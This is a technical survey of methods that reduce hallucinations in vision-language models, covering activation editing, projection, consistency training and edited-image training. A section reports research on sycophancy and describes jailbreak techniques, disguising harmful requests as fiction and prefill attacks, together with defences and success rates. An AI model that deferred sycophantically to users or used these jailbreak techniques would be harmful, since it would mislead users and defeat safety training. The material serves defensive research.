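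The umbrella is the serious case. Both vectors contain a tree, so their difference is zero and the hidden state doesn't change. Raising α and β together doesn't help, because they multiply that difference, and neither does a better image generator. Shi and colleagues treat f(I), the encoder's interpretation of the photo, as the truth about it, so their method can only correct captions that disagree with the encoder.

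They also tested whether drawing a caption makes its errors easier to detect. They added false details to captions, had the generator draw the altered captions, and asked LLaVA to describe both the original photos and the drawings. The descriptions of the photos and drawings differed from each other noticeably more than the original and altered captions did. Some of that gap would probably appear even with unaltered captions, since a picture made from a caption never reproduces the photo exactly.

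### What the edit changed in LLaVA-1.5

On 500 COCO photos, the edit lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 47.8%, or 26 fewer captions with an invented object. CHAIR-I fell from 14.0% to 12.7%. Recall fell only from 81.0% to 80.1%, and the captions stayed the same length. OPERA, which changes how the model chooses its words, reached the same CHAIR-S but reduced recall to 76.8%.

Shi and colleagues also ran the edit with each anchor alone.

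| Anchors used | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Original photo only | 51.4% | 14.2% | 80.6% |
| Drawn picture only | 46.4% | 12.0% | 76.6% |
| Both | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |

The push away from the drawn picture accounts for most of the reduction. On its own, it also made many captions repetitive or limited them to a single object, possibly because it weakens real objects as well as invented ones. In the three-number example, if the caption invents a tree and β is 0.1, the push alone changes the hidden state by (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which weakens the dog and the frisbee along with the tree. Adding the original photo restores the dog and the frisbee.

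The edit had uneven effects on other kinds of error. On MME, a set of yes/no questions, the position score rose from 128.3 to 150.0, but the colour score fell from 170.0 to 167.7. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in colour score to the image generator. A caption that mentions a red car doesn't specify the shade, so the generator picks one, and the edit then pushes the model away from that shade.

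On the COCO version of POPE, average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.7%. The starting point is rather low, since *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.8% for LLaVA-1.5 without any edit. Shi and colleagues took some of their comparison figures from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain. POPE accuracy also depends surprisingly little on how much of the image the model can see. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only about 3%. A higher POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model is making better use of the picture.

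### Choosing the layer and the strength

Shi and colleagues tried the edit at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model. Layer 3 gave the 47.8% above. The edit worked far less well at the adjacent layers, where CHAIR-S was 52.0% (layer 2) and 53.6% (layer 4). At layer 8 it made the model worse, raising CHAIR-S to 57.2%. Every other layer gave between 50.4% and 53.6%, close to the unedited model's 53.0%.

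The researchers say they took their layer and strengths from an earlier editing method, described in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* by Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2025). They therefore didn't pick the best of 32 layers afterwards, in which case one good result could easily be luck. Of the three layers tested in other models, layer 3 also gave the lowest CHAIR-S for LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-8B, and both did worse at the deeper layers than with no edit. InstructBLIP did best at layer 16.

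It is unclear why edits work best at layer 3. The vectors f(I) and f(I′) are in the format of the language model's input, which hidden states probably resemble more in early layers than in late ones. That would explain why deep edits achieve little, but then edits at layers 1 and 2 should also work well, and they barely helped. A developer with a new model would probably have to search for the right layer by scoring captions against gold labels.

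The strength of the edit matters just as much.

| α (pull) | β (push) | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 51.8% | 80.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 47.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 42.4% | 77.5% |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 40.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 38.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 52.0% | 81.7% |

An edit strength of 0.09 lowers CHAIR-S by 1.2 points, and raising the strength to 0.11 lowers it by another 9.4. Because such a small increase can have such a large effect, a strength that is mild for one model could be drastic for another.

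The three-number example correctly predicts that recall drops when the push is stronger than the pull. With α at 0.08 and β at 0.12, objects that appear in both pictures get a net change of −0.04 instead of zero. The example wrongly predicts that recall holds steady when α and β rise together. The generated picture shows a different dog in a different place under a different sky, so the difference between the pictures always includes some real content of the photo, and a stronger edit distorts more of it.

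Shi and colleagues also drew strengths at random from around this range. Keeping the best of five draws gave a CHAIR-S of 40.8% and a recall of 82.0%, both better than the unedited model. However, picking the best draw with CHAIR requires gold labels. The result suggests how much choosing the strength well for each photo could help, but a label-free method would need another way to choose.

### Shorter captions on LLaVA-NeXT

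The edit had its largest effect on LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model. CHAIR-S was 22.4% before the edit and 6.6% after it, and CHAIR-I dropped by about half, to 2.9%. But the average caption also shrank from 168 to 120 words or tokens (the paper doesn't give the unit), and recall dropped from 64.4% to 60.2%. These figures contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that their gains across models come without a loss of caption length or information.

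They propose a combined score that balances the two goals:

combined score = 2qr / (q + r)

Here r is recall and q is 1 minus the average of CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I. For LLaVA-NeXT, the edit raises q from 0.858 to 0.953 but lowers r from 0.644 to 0.602. The combined score rises only from 0.7358 to 0.7377, because the edit makes the captions more cautious and the loss of real objects cancels out nearly all of the benefit.

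Even the direction of the change depends on the measure of hallucination. The score would rise from 0.704 to 0.732 if q used CHAIR-S alone, but fall from 0.764 to 0.743 if q used CHAIR-I alone. CHAIR-S favours short captions, because a caption with fewer objects has fewer chances to include an invented one. CHAIR-I also dropped, meaning that a smaller share of the objects mentioned were invented, which suggests that shorter captions don't fully explain the improvement. But shortening could also lower CHAIR-I if invented objects are more common towards the end of long captions. Cutting the unedited captions to the same length would show how much of the improvement remains.

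The effects on the other two models are small. On InstructBLIP, CHAIR-S fell by one point and CHAIR-I rose slightly. The edited Cambrian-8B has a recall of 53.3% in one table and 52.2% in another, for what appears to be the same edit. Its combined score is slightly above the unedited model's in one table and slightly below it in the other.

### Would any other picture do?

The proposed explanation for the method is that the drawn picture contains the model's hallucinations, so pushing the hidden states away from it removes them. One could test this by replacing the drawn picture with an unrelated one, such as a photo of a kitchen. If CHAIR fell just as much, the content of the drawing would not matter, and the edit might work by disturbing the hidden states in a way that makes the model more cautious.

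None of the reported runs used an unrelated image as the negative anchor. When Shi and colleagues replaced FLUX with OpenAI's GPT-image as the image generator, CHAIR-S was 48.5% and recall 78.7%. They conclude that the benefit comes from drawing the caption and doesn't depend on a particular generator. The swap supports the claim about generators, but it can't show that the benefit comes from drawing the caption, because both generators drew the same captions.

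Some indirect evidence supports their explanation. In the three-number example, an unrelated picture with no dog, frisbee or tree would leave only the pull towards the original photo, and that pull alone achieved little. But a real photo of a kitchen has plenty of content of its own, and nobody knows what pushing away from it would do. When they applied the edit to captions that had no hallucinations, recall changed by between −2 and +1 points depending on the model, so the edit does relatively little damage when there is nothing to correct.

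*Envision, Attend, Then Respond* also presents a method that generates a second picture for each photo, designed for photos that conflict with the model's knowledge of the world. An image generator turns the photo into a version that fits ordinary expectations, and comparing the two locates the unusual parts. The method then contrasts the model's answers to the original and to an altered input built from those parts, to suppress whatever comes from expectation alone. The average improvement on POPE was 6.9%.

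### Steering and projection

Generating a picture for every photo is slow. Yang and colleagues do all their work beforehand and alter text instead of images. They pair each photo with a correct description and with a version in which GPT-3.5 has replaced real objects with plausible invented ones. They run both versions through the model, average the hidden states over the tokens and subtract one average from the other to get one difference vector per photo. Singular value decomposition, which HaloScope also uses, then finds the few directions along which these differences are largest.

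There are two common ways to use such a direction v, scaled to a length of 1. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of it:

new h = h − λv

Projection subtracts as much of v as the hidden state h contains:

new h = h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. After projection, the hidden state has no component along v.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for where things are in the picture and one for invented objects. An ideal direction would be (0, 1), which affects only the invented objects. A direction estimated from examples will probably mix the two, such as (0.6, 0.8).

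| Hidden state | Steering with v = (0, 1) and λ = 3 | Projection with v = (0, 1) | Projection with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), real positions and an invention | (5, 2) | (5, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (5, 0), real positions only | (5, −3) | (5, 0) | (3.2, −2.4) |

Steering subtracts three units whether or not there is an invention to remove. Projection along the ideal direction removes the invention completely and leaves the accurate state unchanged. Projection along the mixed direction removes information about position from both states. For the accurate state, h · v is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the program subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and 36% of the information about position is lost. For the state with an invention, the loss is 84%.

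Position words are a realistic example. When Yang and colleagues converted their directions back into words, the closest matches included "left", "right", "nearby", "background" and "position". A model needs these words to describe where real objects are, even if they also reflect habits of language, as Yang and colleagues argue. They point out that the model uses some of these words more often when the image is distorted. Their argument is plausible, because models often place invented objects somewhere vague, like the background.

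The measured damage is small. LLaVA-1.5's score for positions on MME went from 104.4 to 105.6 after the edit. On POPE, the share of present objects it recognised fell from 89.4% to 87.1%. MiniGPT-4's share fell much further, from 97.1% to 78.5%, but it had been answering yes to nearly everything, and its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 64.3% to 77.2%.

*Revis* (2026) cleans a mixed direction estimated with images by subtracting whatever it shares with a direction estimated from text alone. In the two-number example, removing the part of (0.6, 0.8) that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which points the same way as the ideal direction. At high strengths the original direction could make the model's output break down, but the cleaned one allowed stronger edits.

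Suppressing a model's language priors can be a mistake even when the editing direction isolates them cleanly. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if an image is ambiguous, suppressing these priors can also remove a useful inference. For example, a blurred shape beside a plate is probably a fork.

### Altering photos to find the directions

CIPHER uses the same mathematics, but Dastmalchi and colleagues alter the images and leave the captions alone:

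1. They take 5,000 photos with correct captions from COCO.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrites each caption to include plausible objects that are not in the photo.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mixes the photo with random noise and then removes the noise under the guidance of the false caption. The layout survives, but new things appear, such as a bunch of grapes.
4. They repeat this with five different samples of noise, which gives 25,000 altered images.
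5. The model processes each original photo with its correct caption, and each altered image with the same correct caption.
6. They average the hidden states over the caption's tokens and over the five variants, and subtract the average for the original photo.
7. At each layer, singular value decomposition of the 5,000 differences gives the top r directions.
8. When the model answers, a program projects these directions out of its hidden states in the upper half of the stack.

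The amount of noise in step 3 follows a standard formula:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The noise is mixed into a compressed version of the image. If a is 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the original plus 0.87 times the noise. Too little noise hardly changes the photo, and too much removes the original scene. Dastmalchi and colleagues tried four noise levels, and the one halfway through the generator's noise schedule gave the lowest CHAIR-S.

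The method needs no new annotation, but it needs correct captions to start from. The altered images also don't always contradict those captions. If the caption mentions apples on a table and the generator adds grapes, the caption is incomplete but still true. It becomes false only if the generator replaces the apples. Some of the differences may therefore reflect omissions rather than the hallucinations the method is meant to find.

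The generator may also leave traces in the images. Every altered image has passed through Stable Diffusion and none of the originals have, so the differences between them could include changes in texture or sharpness. Passing the original photos through the generator with their correct captions would show how large this effect is, but Dastmalchi and colleagues report no such test. They trained simple classifiers to tell original from altered hidden states. The classifiers were right 86–89% of the time for altered images and 73–80% for altered text. Dastmalchi and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that altered images give a more meaningful signal, but traces of the generator would also make the classifiers' task easier.

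### CIPHER compared with Nullu

The table gives CHAIR-S for three models, along with the number of directions that CIPHER removes, known as the rank.

| Model | Unedited | Nullu | CIPHER | CIPHER's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% | 64 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 32 |

The scores for LLaVA-1.5 are much lower than the 53.0% that Shi and colleagues start from, mainly because these captions stop at 64 tokens. CIPHER beats Nullu by 2 to 3 points on all three models. It doesn't seem to make the captions leave out real objects. In a separate test with longer captions, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 64.6% of the objects present, up from 64.1%.

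The comparison is less direct than it looks, because Dastmalchi and colleagues copied the figures for Nullu and the unedited models from the Nullu paper. They also chose the rank by grid search. For LLaVA-1.5 they tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and kept 8 because it gave the lowest CHAIR scores. They searched over layers in a similar way, and the best result from that search is the same 13.05% they report as the final score. They seem to have tuned the method on the test they used to evaluate it, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new photos. It also means they used gold labels to choose the settings.

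The results depend heavily on the settings. Projecting at layers 16–32 gave 13.1%, but stopping at layer 24 gave 18.1%, only a little better than no edit. Nullu is just as sensitive to its settings. On LLaVA-1.5 it has almost no effect with two directions (20.2%), works best with four (15.2%) and gets worse again with eight (17.8%). Yang and colleagues also chose their settings by a search and say they have no theory that predicts the best ones.

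Another experiment raises doubts about what the directions represent. Dastmalchi and colleagues compared three ways of building the pairs for LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR-S was 15.2% with only the text altered, 13.1% with only the image altered, and 15.7% with both altered. The text-only scores are identical to Nullu's published ones, so they probably didn't come from a new run. When both were altered, if the false caption that guided the new image also served as the text, the caption and image agreed and the pair contained little or no hallucination. Directions from such pairs should have little to do with hallucination, yet removing them still lowered CHAIR-S from 20.4% to 15.7%. Much of the benefit may come from removing some prominent direction, whatever it represents. Projecting out random directions, or directions from photos altered in harmless ways, would help test this.

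### Cost and risk

Generating a picture from each caption requires two captions and one generated picture for every answer. CIPHER needs 25,000 generated pictures at the start but adds almost no work afterwards. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, it processed 0.70 items a second, the same as the unedited model, while OPERA processed 0.10. Once a developer has more than 25,000 photos to describe, generating a picture from each caption takes more generated pictures than CIPHER does.

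An odd image from the generator affects only one caption, but a flaw in CIPHER's altered images affects every answer the model gives, including answers that were already correct. However, CIPHER doesn't depend on the model's first caption or on a comparison that can cancel out, so it could in principle reduce some errors that originate in the encoder.

Directions computed in advance are more practical for a service that describes large numbers of everyday photos. Generating an image from each caption makes more sense for a small number of important images, where a person could also look at the generated image to see what the model got wrong.

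### Changing the weights for good

A developer can also make an edit permanent. Nullu does this by applying its projection to the weights once, so nothing extra runs when the model answers. *DreamRealm* goes further and uses altered images as training data. ALEAHallu falls between the two and trains a single weight matrix. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) present this method in *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs*.

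Hu and colleagues asked a model for two descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photos. They told it to stick to what was visible in one prompt and invited it to speculate in the other. GPT-4o then graded the descriptions, so the supervision signal comes from a judge model. The researchers kept the 2,091 photos where only the speculative description had hallucinations. They then found the layer where the hidden states of the two descriptions were furthest apart, and chose one weight matrix in that layer to edit.

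Training has two stages. The first keeps the model's weights fixed and learns five artificial tokens that, when placed before the prompt, make the speculative description as likely as possible. The second trains the chosen matrix so that the model gives the careful description despite those tokens, with a penalty that keeps its answers to normal prompts close to what they were. The idea is that a model that describes the image carefully despite a strong push to ignore it will do even better without that push.

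On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 56.4% to 39.3% and recall rose from 69.5% to 74.2%. The choice of layer mattered, since editing a random one gave a CHAIR-S of 55.4%. But much of the improvement doesn't require an edit. When Hu and colleagues left the weights alone and used only the prompt that asks for visible information, CHAIR-S fell to 45.8% and recall rose to 78.5%. The prompt and the full method both get about 0.74 on the combined score that Shi and colleagues propose.

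The results on other tests are mixed. On the COCO version of POPE, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random. It fell from 80.8% to 80.2% when they were objects that often appear alongside what is in the photo, so the edit did not help with the kind of mistake captioning models make most readily. The MiniGPT-4 figures are hard to use because the row for the unedited model is identical to the one for LLaVA-1.5, presumably through a copying error.

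## Training on pairs of original and altered inputs

CIPHER uses altered photos only to find directions in the hidden states. A developer can also train a model directly on altered inputs. Each altered input then needs a target, the answer that training should make more likely. The right target depends on whether the alteration should change the answer.

Consistency training uses alterations that shouldn't change the right answer. If a user adds "I think it's 5" to the question of what 2 + 2 is, the right answer is still 4, so the model's answer to the plain question can serve as the target for the altered one, and nobody has to write it. *DreamRealm* uses alterations that should change the answer. If somebody paints a second dog into a photo, the right answer to "How many dogs are there?" changes from one to two, and the target is known from the alteration.

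### Giving the same answer with and without a cue

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) proposed training the model, without gold labels, to answer as if the user had given no opinion. When they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of misleading cue, biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks and by an average of 37% for kinds of cue not in the training data.

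At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a scene in a novel. They call the plain prompt "clean" and the prompt with the cue or disguise "wrapped". The token version of the method works like this:

1. Take a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
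2. Have the model answer it before any training.
3. Add a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 2 to the wrapped prompt from step 3.

### Matching hidden states

The activation version trains the model to have the same hidden states for both prompts. Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to test whether this could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the clean prompt and recorded its hidden states at every layer and token. They then ran it on the wrapped prompt and overwrote its hidden states with the recorded ones. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time with patching, compared with 49% without it. Overwriting only a single middle layer raised the rate to 65%.

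Patching needs a clean version of the prompt, which nobody has when a real user mixes an opinion into a question. The activation version therefore trains the model to produce the clean states by itself, by minimising

loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is a hidden state of the model in training, and h₀ is the matching state of the original model, which stays fixed. The shared tokens are the identical text at the end of both prompts. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the sum and one for the user's opinion. If the clean state is (3, 0) and the wrapped state is (3, 2), the squared distance is 4, and training pushes the second number towards zero.

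When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every token position, training became unstable, so they matched only the text after the cue. This weakens the method against jailbreaks that add text at the end of the prompt, because few shared tokens follow the added text. After training, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 64% of the time, a gain of 15 points, compared with 37 points from patching.

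### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

In the sycophancy tests, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The first number in each cell is how often the model avoids the user's answer, and the second is its accuracy on the questions without a cue.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 61.0% | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
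| Token version | 61.7% / 61.6% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |
| Activation version | 64.0% / 58.6% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| Preference pairs | 72.0% / 60.9% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 73.0% / 89.6% |
| Answers from an older model | 61.8% / 52.8% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |

Both versions made the two Gemma models 12 to 15 points better at resisting the user, with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini, a commercial model, already resisted most cues and gained much less. The preference pairs used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen one and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. Training on these pairs worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

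For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were made directly and fulfilled when they were disguised. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless requests in it resemble jailbreaks.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
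| None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Token version | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation version | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Preference pairs | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2% | 87.5% |

The token version stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help. The activation version caused few extra refusals but left more than half of the attacks working. Using both versions together did no better than the token version alone.

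*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token version also works on problems where matching internal states fails. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial", and the model continues from there. Training with the token version completely removed the effect of these attacks, while the versions that match internal states gave the model almost nothing to learn from. This is probably because a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the states for the harmful request are the same with or without the forged opening. In another test, users repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers until its replies resembled distress. The token version nearly eliminated such replies, but all three versions that match internal states made them more common.

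### Fresh and stale answers

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons not to reuse good answers from an earlier project. The developer's rules may have changed since, so training on old refusals would teach the model an outdated policy. An older model's answers may also be worse than the new model's own, and training on them could make the new model less capable. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating its targets just before training.

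In the sycophancy experiment, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it trained on old answers, which supports the worry about capability. But those answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model from another company, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age.

In the jailbreak experiments, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. With Gemma 3 4B, old answers cut successful attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for the token version. With Gemini, more attacks succeeded with old answers, but there were fewer needless refusals. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with old answers than with fresh ones. There is good evidence that a much weaker model's answers do harm, but little reason to discard answers that are one generation old. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger model's answers can do harm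 too, when LLaVA was trained on captions by Qwen3-VL.

Even fresh targets go out of date, because the model changes during training and the targets don't. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then helps to score each token:

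score = ln p(token, given the wrapped prompt) − ln p₀(token, given the clean prompt)

Here p comes from the model in training and p₀ from the frozen copy. Suppose the user suggests answer C. The model gives C a probability of 0.7 with the cue, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1 without it. The score is ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95, and training makes C less likely. Across three models, the user's wrong answer appeared 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on fixed targets and 8.1% after training with this method.

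The method also did less damage to other abilities. After sycophancy training with fixed targets, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general tests. It lost no more than about 7 when it wrote new answers at each step, but writing them takes more computation.

### When the clean answer is wrong

All these methods depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. If it answers the clean prompt wrongly, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they avoided this by keeping only requests that the model had refused when asked directly. To do the same for factual questions, a developer would need gold labels to tell which clean answers are right.

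The problem is most obvious when the user's hint is correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models, Gemma and Llama, on 1,213 questions, of which 239 came with a correct hint. Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the hint, and was therefore wrong, on 144 of those 239 questions, and Llama's on 114. In these cases, training taught the model to ignore the correct hint and repeat its wrong answer.

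Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. This was true of the token version, the activation version, a version that matches attention patterns and one that uses reinforcement learning. The effect also depended on the hint's position. Every training hint came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, the activation version removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

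Gold labels didn't solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tried a variant of the token version that used them to correct the target whenever the hint was right and the model's answer was wrong. The model then followed correct hints more often than after ordinary consistency training, but it also followed wrong hints more often. This may be because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a good hint from a bad one.

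Some of the benefit may not come from the pairs. In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same answers without adding any cues. The model followed the trained cue less, and the reduction was two thirds as large as with the token version. The same control made Llama follow cues more.

Consistency training can make an already sycophantic model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training raised the rate of confirming wrong answers by 10.0 points on average with the token version and 18.8 with the activation version. Africa and Mani point out that these models' clean answers often already contained the bad behaviour.

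### Making the wrong answer true

*DreamRealm* starts from questions that a vision-language model gets wrong, so the model's original answer can't be the target for the original image. Instead, the method builds a second image for which the wrong answer is right:

1. Take an image, a question and a gold answer from an existing collection, and keep the question if the model answers it wrongly.
2. Collect more wrong answers by sampling the model with extra randomness and by listing other possible values, such as other numbers, colours or clock times.
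3. Rank the wrong answers by how probable the model finds them, and keep the top few. For a photo of three elephants, "4" came first and "2" second.
4. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro plan the smallest change that would make a wrong answer true, and have GPT-Image-2 make it.
5. Have Gemini check the result. For some questions it answers from the edited image without seeing the intended answer.
6. Have people check each image against its answer, and then check that no answer fits two images of the same set.

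In one recorded case, the question was "What is the size of the red block?" The gold answer was "small" and the wrong answer was "large", so the image generator enlarged the block and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

The pipeline needs gold answers in step 1 to identify which answers are wrong. The training set also leaves out any error that Gemini can't diagnose even when given the gold answer, or for which the generator can't draw the change.

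### Matching answers to images

Training uses a matrix of scores, one for each combination of image and answer. The score is the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

score = (ln p(token 1) + … + ln p(token T)) / T

With one original and one edit, there are four scores. The probabilities here are invented, and each answer is a single token.

| Answer | Original image (small block) | Edited image (large block) |
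|---|---|---|
| "Small" | ln 0.30 = −1.20 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 |
| "Large" | ln 0.50 = −0.69 | ln 0.70 = −0.36 |

The model is wrong about the original image, where it prefers "large". The loss has three parts:

- The supervised part makes the two correct combinations more likely. It is the average of their scores with the sign reversed, (1.20 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.78.
- The answer part asks which answer fits each image. The correct answer's share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375 for the original and 0.70 / (0.10 + 0.70) = 0.875 for the edit. Averaging −ln of the two shares gives 0.56.
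- The image part asks which image fits each answer. The correct image's share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 for "small" and 0.70 / (0.50 + 0.70) = 0.58 for "large", which gives 0.41.

The answer and image parts each count half, so the total is 0.78 + 0.28 + 0.21, or about 1.27. The image part penalises a model whose answers don't depend on the picture. If the model gave "large" the same probability for both images, the correct image's share for that answer would be only 0.5, however high that probability was.

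On HallusionBench, a test of 951 questions about images and charts, Qwen3.5-9B scored 80.0% after training with the full loss. It scored 76.6% without the image part of the loss and 75.2% without the answer part. Preference fine-tuning on the same data gave 69.1%, below the untrained model's 71.6%.

### Results on three models

The researchers built a separate training set from each model's own mistakes. The table shows scores before and after training. MMVP uses pairs of questions about fine visual details, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

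| Model | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pair accuracy | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% → 80.0% | 63.3% → 74.7% | 30.3% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.3% → 73.1% | 56.0% → 59.3% | 13.3% → 11.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.0% → 74.2% | 53.3% → 56.7% | 12.0% → 15.3% |

All three models got better at answering questions, but InternVL3.5 got worse at describing images. Its score on another visual test, CV-Bench-2D, fell by about one point, and its CHAIR-S rose by 3.3 points, from 36 captions with an invented object to 46 out of only 300. A change that small could be chance, and so could Qwen2.5-VL's improvement of five captions. Qwen3.5's drop from 91 such captions to 26 is too large to dismiss as chance.

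The training data may explain why question answering improved more reliably than captioning. About 40% of the approved pairs are counting questions and another 11% are about telling the time, while only 3% are scene descriptions.

### Guided and random edits

*DreamRealm* is based on the idea that edits should target the model's own mistakes. It tests this idea by training Qwen3.5-9B on several versions of the data.

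| Training data | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pair accuracy | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.3% | 30.3% |
| Original images only | 62.2% | 62.7% | 11.0% |
| Originals and random small edits | 70.8% | 69.3% | 8.0% |
| Originals and edits based on the model's usual wrong answer | 74.7% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Full data, with edits for other likely wrong answers too | 80.0% | 74.7% | 8.7% |

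Guided edits clearly help the model answer questions. A model trained on the full data scored 9 points higher on HallusionBench and 5 points higher on MMVP than one trained on random edits. The full data also did better than the model's usual wrong answers alone, but part of that advantage may come from having more edited images.

For captions, the random edits gave the best score, but they beat the full data by only two captions out of 300. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original images and their gold answers reduced the number of captions with an invented object from 91 to 33, so most of the improvement in CHAIR-S did not come from the contrast between true and edited images. Training on short answers may have made the captions shorter or more cautious. *DreamRealm* reports CHAIR-S without recall, which would help to show whether this happened.

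### What the images and the reviewers cost

The full data set covers all three models. The researchers began with 633,251 scored wrong answers and selected 169,944 of them.

| Stage | Number | Share of candidates entering synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering synthesis | 142,647 | 100% |
| Successful edits | 137,097 | 96% |
| Human-approved pairs | 43,483 | 30% |

Nearly all the candidates produced an edited image, but fewer than a third of those images reached the final set. The 93,614 excluded images include both duplicates and images that reviewers rejected, and the published counts don't separate the two. The yield ranged from 24% in one batch to 52% in another.

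Generating an image cost 0.35 yuan, about six times the 0.0568 yuan it cost to review a sample. At one image per successful edit, the images cost at least 48,000 yuan, or 1.10 yuan per approved pair. Reviewing every successful edit once would cost about 7,800 yuan, or 0.18 yuan per approved pair. Leaving out the reviewers would save about 14% of the total, or about 25% if the second round of review cost as much as the first. The true share is probably lower, because these figures exclude the cost of failed images and Gemini's checks.

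This weakens the cost argument for leaving people out. In this pipeline, the automatic part costs more than the reviewers, who add little to the cost of keeping bad images out of the training set. The argument still holds for long captions, because one check for *DetailVerifyBench* cost 12 yuan, enough to pay for 34 images.

### Injecting hallucinations into captions

A cheaper way to make pairs is to alter the caption and leave the image alone. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, call their method APASI. It needs no image generator, judge model or annotators:

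1. The model describes a photo. Its caption becomes the chosen answer.
2. A program picks a sentence to replace, with later sentences more likely to be picked because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption.
3. The program looks up an object that often appears in the model's captions alongside the objects in this one, but that this caption doesn't mention.
4. The model, without seeing the photo, completes a sentence that begins with something like "In the background, a chair can be seen".
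5. The new sentence replaces the old one, and the altered caption becomes the rejected answer.

The chosen caption may contain hallucinations of its own. The method only needs the altered caption to be worse. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a standard form of preference fine-tuning:

loss = −ln σ(β × (change in log probability of the chosen caption − change for the rejected one))

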